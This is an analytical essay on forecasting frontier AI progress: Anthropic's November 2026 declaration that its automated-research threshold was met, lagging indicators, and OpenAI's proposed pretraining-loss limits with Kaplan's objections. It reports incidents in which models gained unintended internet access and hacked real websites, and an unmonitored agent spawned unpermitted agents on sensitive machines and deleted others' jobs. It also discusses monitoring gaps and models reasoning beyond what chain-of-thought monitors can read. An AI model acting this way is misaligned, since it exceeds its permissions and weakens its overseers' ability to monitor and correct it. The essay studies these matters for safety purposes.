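Many models have landed close to the trend, though surprising ones get most of the attention. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, whose horizon METR had measured at 1 hour 32 minutes. A doubling every 196 days predicts a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, exactly what METR measured. The exact match was luck, because on METR's revised tasks the same method predicts 3 hours and METR measured about 3 hours 34 minutes.

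GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known disappointment. Many people expected a lot from its huge pretraining run, but it scored below o1, which was already available. Its score was still almost exactly what the trend from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted. More pretraining had continued that trend, but forecasters had begun to judge new models by the faster trend of reasoning models. They had to decide which family GPT-4.5 belonged to, and that choice changed the predicted score by several points.

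Between September 2024 and November 2025, eight models each set a new record on Epoch AI's index. One of them, o1, raised the record by nearly 6 points, and the other seven raised it by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

Steps between leading public models stayed small in 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. A line from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in November 2025, reaches a little over 164 when extended to September 2026, within 2 points of GPT-6 Astra.

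The trend line for public models held up well through a year in which Anthropic privately made an unusually large advance. A forecaster who sees only released models can predict all of them correctly and still not know what companies have internally. Anthropic's customers can't use Model 2, and the public learned about it from a report published weeks after the period it covered.

### The developers' own record

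Developers see their models months before anyone else and may forecast them much better than outsiders can. This is hard to know because few have published dated, numerical predictions along with the results. OpenAI's 2023 forecasts for GPT-4 remain an exception. Without a forecast made before training, outsiders can't tell from the size of the step to Mythos Preview whether Anthropic was surprised. The company could have expected a stronger model but not its hacking ability, or expected both, or neither.

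Risk reports could fill this gap, but the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) covers only existing models. Mowshowitz would like such reports to project the risks from future models too. A useful entry would briefly state the next model's expected index score, its expected success rate on a few dangerous tasks, an 80% range for each, and a date by which the company would publish the results.

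Parekh relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had shocked the companies' own researchers. The report is worth taking seriously, but the surprise can't be measured because nobody knows what those researchers had expected. Researchers who weren't shocked also had less reason to talk to a journalist.

Companies' actions are somewhat more informative. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Any forecasts it had made had not kept it from starting those runs, so it was still relying on being able to stop partway. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. An early forecast should make that kind of decision possible, though the company may have needed more time for security work it was going to do anyway.

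This record can be read as fairly reassuring. Large jumps have been rare, and trends have usually caught up with them within a few models. Companies noticed the two clearest jumps, o1 and Mythos Preview, before releasing the models widely, and Anthropic had time to restrict access to Mythos Preview. On this reading, a developer should extend the trend, add a margin for an occasional jump and test thoroughly.

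But a company that measures a model's abilities promptly can still be slow to learn what the model has done with them. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI.

A single large jump near the critical threshold would also be enough to cross it. Suppose a company's models normally improve by 2 points, but one release in twenty improves by 10. The company plans to stop as soon as a model is within 6 points of the threshold. A jump from far below does no harm, because the next model is still short of the threshold. A jump from 10 or 8 points below reaches or passes it. Each of those two releases has a 5% chance of being a jump, so the company has about a 10% chance of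 reaching or crossing the threshold, even though 95% of its releases follow the trend. Stopping 12 points away would remove the risk if no jump ever exceeded 10 points. The company would have to infer that maximum from past jumps, and it would still need to know where the threshold was.

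## Anthropic's November 2026 decision: a threshold declared met on a forecast

If AI speeds up AI research, the steps between models get larger or come sooner, and any safety buffer gives less time. Anthropic has a capability threshold for this danger, and on 10 November 2026 it declared the threshold met. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, whereas with Claude Opus 4 it had acted on test results from a finished model.

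### The threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two ways to meet this threshold. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research. Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring on every other danger in the policy very quickly.

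Anthropic doesn't think its models are close to replacing its staff. One of its tests, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's employees have solved. It leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview already handles reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%, well above Model 2's 62.8%.

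The route through faster progress has more conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, and not just extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

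Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. In an ordinary year, a company might use three times as much compute and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the pace, it would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Reading "double" as an 18-fold gain would set the bar far too low, because that is only about 1.3 times the usual pace.

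In its August risk report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic calls the threshold "a potential early warning". The danger it has in mind is a period in which the results of AI research speed up further AI research, and effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Even 81-fold growth in a year would be below that range.

### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

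Anthropic adds that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and its own example shows a large difference. If compute keeps tripling each year whatever the researchers do, better algorithms must supply a 27-fold gain, up from threefold, to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its old pace.

Researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

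pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × E)

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments. If E grows no faster than before, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Cotra isn't sure how much of the speedup comes from AI, so she allows for a pace two to three times the old one, which requires four to nine times the labour. In the same model, a company that doubled its researchers' output would make algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast. Its effective scale would grow about 14-fold a year instead of ninefold, and overall progress would be only about 20% faster.

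Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that Anthropic would now need about ten times the labour. She notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times, for their own speedup.

Such reports are weak evidence. In its April essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took a fourfold gain to mean that AI helps Anthropic's technical staff as much as quadrupling their working hours without AI would. It called a gain that large very unlikely at the time. Measured output can be just as misleading. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

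### From August to November

Anthropic published its risk report in August, covering events up to 15 July. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote, in a passage missing from the public version, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

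Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, followed on 26 October. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of one paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it amended the paragraph to admit that this had already happened.

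In the same amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

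METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and, according to Brinsa, thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

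On 9 November Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model.

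These last two statements can both be true, as Zinner points out, because the card concerns one model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. The change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days is harder to explain. METR's reports appeared in that time, but Anthropic had the right to redact them and must have read them earlier. Anthropic also said it was still assessing the data and promised further reports.

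### Lagging indicators

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which change only after the thing they measure has changed. Its main lagging indicator is its internal capability index, which reflects faster research only after the company has used the results to train and test a better model.

Suppose a company's index normally rises by 1 point a month, and its research suddenly begins to move twice as fast. Individual models typically land within 2 points of the trend, so the company would want a model about 4 points above it before ruling out luck. Its researchers need four months at the new pace to gain those 4 extra points, and training and testing a model that uses their work takes another five. The company sees the acceleration nine months after it began, when its researchers have already done work that would have taken eighteen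 months at the old pace.

Averaging adds a further delay when the pace rises gradually. If the pace climbs steadily from the old rate to three times that rate over a year, the average for the year is twice the old rate. A company that waits for the average to double will recognise the doubling at the end of the year, six months after the pace itself doubled.

In November 2026, METR published its estimate of the faster progress, which it dated from October 2025. Its view that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026 came almost four months after that date. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months did before. A rule that waits for such measurements therefore takes effect after the threshold has been crossed, when models built by faster research may already be helping to build the next ones.

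Leading indicators, such as employees' estimates of the time they save, change earlier but are less informative about progress. In Cotra's model, merely doubling the pace of overall progress requires roughly the 12-fold speedup that staff reported. Tests of individual tasks could fall between the two kinds of indicator, since a company can run them as soon as a model exists, but they have stopped working for Anthropic's best models. In the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Without them, it had to rely more on the slow index and on judgement.

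In its May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### Whether progress had already doubled

If the pace had already doubled by November, Anthropic was late in declaring something that had already happened. The best outside evidence on whether it had is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

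METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If these figures are treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its models.

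Unreleased models mattered a great deal. Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos Preview was a one-time improvement and nothing else had changed. Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration had risen during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 in a later system card, and adding recent internal models raised the figure to 1.9. The size of the acceleration surprised people who study the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

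The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because the threshold is about automated research. Epoch AI had found that reasoning models sped up progress from 2024, so progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively put AI's share at about 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

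That share affects whether Anthropic had met its own definition. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the best past pace and the pace Anthropic would now expect without AI's help. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes supplied 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. On these figures, Anthropic had nearly doubled its past pace but was clearly short of doubling the pace without AI, which it exceeded by a factor of only 1.6.

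Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She read the public report differently and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if the past pace is the right comparison and if 1.9 is close enough to 2 given how uncertain the measurement is.

Anthropic needed to forecast only a modest rise in the pace, from 1.9 to 2 by one comparison or from 1.6 to 2 by the other. At the time, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Forecasting this rise was much easier than predicting a new ability in a model before training it.

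Anthropic could also have acted sooner. With Opus 4, it had added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. By that standard, the private admission in August that the pace might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 would have been enough reason to act. Under the 2026 policy, the company has to determine that the threshold is met, so it can continue as before while it is unsure.

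### A forecast that outsiders cannot check

Zinner points out that Anthropic's declaration didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a date and a figure, no result in 2027 could show that the forecast was wrong. Two days after the filing, Zinner could also find no separate announcement of the declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

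METR could not fill the gap, because Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could bring the danger closer. But the public then has to trust conclusions it can't examine, and even METR, which saw the evidence, wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

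Anthropic made the declaration in its prospectus, where it had two incentives to declare the threshold met. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, so an investor could read the declaration as good news about the product. Investors can also sue a company over a misleading prospectus, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to insist on disclosing a risk early. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it would be from a company with something to lose by making it.

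The forecasts could still be checked without giving rivals anything useful. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic let METR see its forecasts of a future model's results. Once that model exists, METR could compare the forecasts with the actual results and, if Anthropic agreed, publish only the size of the error. Anthropic's next risk report would be a natural place for the comparison. It is due by mid-February 2027, because Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months.

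### What the declaration sets in motion

Anthropic's own plan for this threshold, which doesn't include a pause, commits the company to ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also commits the company to an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic also plans systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and in-house testers who find more ways round its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. It would report publicly on these measures, with at least one independent reviewer.

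Most of this was unfinished when Anthropic made the declaration. In its published safety roadmap, Anthropic had moved the target date for the first phase of the security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on more basic improvements first. It also doubted that networks isolated from outside connections would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

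The monitoring had gaps too. Mowshowitz describes an incident from the August report in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents, without monitoring or permission checks, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. The company acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such computers. Mowshowitz considered its progress on the planned safeguards marginal and thought even the full set would be inadequate.

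Anthropic sets a higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, it thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that states can't steal its models, that malicious insiders can't misuse them and that the models have no dangerous goals. But it writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay its own work if necessary to meet a similar standard. It would struggle to show that while OpenAI's public models score about as well as its own. It also aims to follow the recommendations if it can be confident that the other leading developers are following them, and writes that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances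 too.

The November decision also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded from the pace of progress that the threshold had been met, but it didn't name a model. It could therefore say that the review requirement applied to none of its models. METR has reviewed its reports anyway, but the policy might not require Anthropic to seek another review.

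Anthropic still deserves credit for the decision. Its rule allowed it to act on a forecast, and it did so although it could have used its newest model as an excuse to wait. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold without apparent harm, the company would rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared its threshold met while most measurements were still below it. This may have been easier because the declaration required little that Anthropic had not already planned.

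The value of the early warning depends on how soon the danger could follow. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, so a year with a thousandfold gain is only about 3.1 times the normal pace. If the pace doubled every year, it would go from 2 to 3.1 times normal in about eight months. Diminishing returns or a shortage of compute could make this much slower, but Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. The first phase of Anthropic's security research had already slipped by four and a half months, more than half of those eight months.

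## OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, twelve days after Anthropic declared its threshold met, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading laboratories adopt common limits on pretraining loss, which developers can measure early, while a model is still in pretraining. Anthropic had judged its own acceleration largely by measures that change late. Under the proposal, no laboratory would go below a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. It could then train down to the next limit. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

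Loss has the advantage that it can be predicted. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, so a laboratory could expect to know around the start of a large run whether the base model would cross a limit. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a compute threshold doesn't account for. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, preferred loss to compute for this reason, though he was unsure that it was exactly the right metric.

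### Unseen code as the test

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own source code, which it keeps out of the training data, and calls the result log-perplexity. Private code makes a good test because it has never been on the internet, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team who still considered it the best such test they had. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for a company's code).

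The table gives the figures Pachocki highlighted, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (Cornelißen and overfeed.news, 2026). The third column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
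| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Usable chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.80 | Recent models | over 44% | Large gains in cybersecurity and maths |
| about 0.76 | A newer model | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in that window, and he thinks it's possible that nobody is testing for them today.

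Once OpenAI reports a base model with a loss of 0.70 or less, other people can score the forecast, but only loosely. "Transformative" is open to interpretation, and "expect" could mean a probability of 60% or 95%. The forecast could also come true for reasons unrelated to loss. OpenAI's reasoning models transformed what AI could do in 2024 and 2025 while the company's loss hardly changed, and a similar advance could happen to arrive while loss is in the window. A stricter forecast would list abilities that should and should not appear between 0.68 and 0.70, with a probability for each.

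### From 0.76 to 0.70

METR published its analysis of OpenAI's figures two days after Pachocki's post. Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year.

At the earlier pace, OpenAI would need nearly three years to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 (0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7), and at the later pace it would need less than five months. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model OpenAI has released, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If loss keeps falling at the later pace from those two points, OpenAI will have an internal model in the window by about February 2027 and a public one by about April.

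The earlier line would have predicted 2026 very poorly. Extending it from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 in March 2023 gives a loss of 0.76 around the start of 2030.

The steep line is also uncertain, because it depends on a few models from a period of less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates a speedup of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Taking the earlier pace as 0.022 a year, a fourfold speedup would bring loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in about eight months, and a tenfold speedup would do so in a little over three.

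The pace may also not last. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user suggests a mundane explanation for the break in the trend. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. It could then use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

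On this account, part of the fall in 2026 was catching up, and the average pace since GPT-4 may be a better guide than the steep line. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in the three years and eight months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 0.04 a year. At that pace it would reach 0.70 in a year and a half. The three forecasts therefore range from next spring to the summer of 2029, even though loss is what forecasters predict best. OpenAI can train small models with its newest methods, so its own range is presumably much narrower.

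Anthropic's figures help a little in choosing between these explanations. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account of a company catching up. By 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, so outsiders who see only released models would miss about half of the 2026 fall.

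### A small test set and a new tokenizer

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of how the company measured loss. thezvi doubts this but thinks it's possible because OpenAI admits that its set of unseen code is small.

A small set is more likely to be unrepresentative than to produce much random error. If it contained a lot of code in one style, a company that happened to add similar code to its training data would see a large drop in loss without a matching gain elsewhere. Random error can be small even with a small set, because every model predicts the same tokens and the difficult passages are difficult for all of them.

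OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's negative log probabilities for a file add up to 1,000. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. If a newer tokenizer splits it into 900 and the total stays the same, the loss is 1.11, although the model predicts the file equally well. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would avoid this, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. An uncorrected change in 2024 would distort comparisons between GPT-4 and its successors, but it couldn't explain a break in the trend in 2026.

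### Which ability arrives at which loss

Pachocki argues that models soon saturate any benchmark for a particular task, whereas perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. According to 机器之心, he also values it as a warning of abilities that nobody has explicitly tested for, available before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

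As his most striking evidence, Cornelißen reports that solutions to long-open mathematical problems recently began to appear one after another in a single thread on OpenAI's Slack, as soon as the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring would have difficulty keeping up.

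In a post that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart's vertical axis. He appears to be right about the abilities in Pachocki's series. Someone who knew in 2023 the exact loss of every future OpenAI model would still not have known whether original mathematics would begin at 0.85, 0.76 or 0.60.

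Snell and colleagues made a narrower prediction of this kind, correctly forecasting the loss at which OpenLLaMA models would start to succeed on four benchmarks. But they knew which tasks they were interested in and had examples of each to fine-tune on. Du and colleagues found a loss threshold for exam questions only after their models had passed it, and Pachocki also matched abilities to losses after the fact.

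Pachocki says that lower loss will bring something new, and Yudkowsky says that nobody knows what. Both can be right, which would make it hard to choose a limit. If laboratories agreed to stop at 0.70 and a dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.72, they would stop too late. Closely spaced limits would give them more chances to look for new abilities, but at OpenAI's recent pace, it would reach limits spaced 0.03 apart about every ten weeks.

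Lockwood's quotations suggest that people at OpenAI had long been aware of this. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

It is also hard to judge how much a given fall in loss matters. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post about measures of AI progress, compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. According to Cornelißen, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that small improvements near the floor could correspond to large jumps in ability. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about an eighth if the floor is 0.30.

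In small-scale experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that loss tracks ability only while the training data mixture stays the same. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that adjusting the share of code in the mixture can still improve pretraining. A company that doubled that share would probably lower its loss on code, but its model might not get better at biology. A loss of 0.70 reached this way would mean something different from the same loss reached through a better architecture. Cornelißen notes that researchers at Google DeepMind had shown in January that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the better one.

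Loss and measured capability are only loosely related, even within one company. According to 机器之心's figures, Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's capability index, though their losses differ by 0.002. Fable 5.2 scores only 2 points higher than Opus 5.5, though their losses differ by 0.006.

On 5 December three METR researchers suggested why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while the capability indexes did not. Techkoll reports that they think models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when reasoning at length, as well as in loss. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between this skill and low loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both improve scores on benchmarks that don't limit output length, so a surge in one could follow a surge in the other without a visible break in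 the overall trend. METR describes this only as a possible explanation, and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and welcomes Pachocki's figures, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which accounted for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had already acknowledged this, and his proposal mentions other measurements alongside loss, so the two agree that loss is not enough by itself.

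Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks such choices need not leave the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the laboratory would have no reason to avoid these choices. To score worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

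This is a strong objection to limits that each company checks for itself. It is weaker if outsiders can examine a run, because someone who had seen the company's earlier runs would notice an unexplained change to the end of pretraining. But a company could have legitimate reasons for many of these changes, and companies may gradually adopt them without intending to cheat.

Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push labs toward smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, perhaps moving some ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. He considers this riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense training can amplify a reward mistake in any one of them. 杨 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

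To support this, Kaplan published scores from an automated audit of four models that Anthropic post-trained at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The audit compares base models of different strengths, not different amounts of reinforcement learning, so it is some evidence that a stronger base does no harm, but it doesn't establish that a weaker base with more reinforcement learning would be worse.

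Kaplan also concedes the other side's main worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. It has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that better pretraining would also help the models that monitor other models.

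Pachocki's measure looks better in this light than as a measure of general intelligence. If METR's suggestion is right, loss mainly reflects what a model can do within each token, and the remaining capability comes from reasoning over many tokens, which a monitor can at least try to read. A limit on loss would then restrict the reasoning that monitors can't see, until developers found another way to see it. Laboratories could check this more directly by measuring which tasks a model can do without writing out any reasoning.

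### Limits on more than loss

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, together with how far people remain involved in it. These are closer than loss to what developers fear, but they come later. A laboratory can test for evasion only after it has a model that might be able to evade its monitors, and Anthropic's own difficulties in November show how late a measurement of research speedup can come.

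Two arrangements would reduce the harm from finding out late that a system has crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test the strongest internal models before the public knows of them. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that laboratories wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research. 机器之心 reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic made this decision without any agreed limit in place.

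The same day, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out a broader version of Pachocki's plan. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest using the same measure as Pachocki.

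This version relies more on loss as a measure of capability than Pachocki's did. To convert a permitted margin over human ability into a loss limit of, say, 0.70, somebody would have to know how capable a model with that loss will be, and in which fields. Yudkowsky's remark applies more strongly here, since a model could be far better than people at mathematics and worse than them at other work.

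The laboratories would also need comparable figures. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but the two companies used different text, so the figures can't be compared. thezvi argues that this doesn't matter much at first, because the trend within one company's models is informative, and he wants Google and others to publish their figures. A company could set limits on its own scale, but rivals would then be unable to tell whether one company's limit of 0.70 was much stricter than another's 0.22.

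OpenAI and Anthropic can't exchange their test sets, since private code stops being a good test once a competitor has seen it. An independent evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and measure every laboratory's base models on it, using loss per character so that differences between tokenizers didn't affect the results. That would put all the models on the same scale, but two models with equal losses could still have quite different abilities because their developers had trained them on different data.
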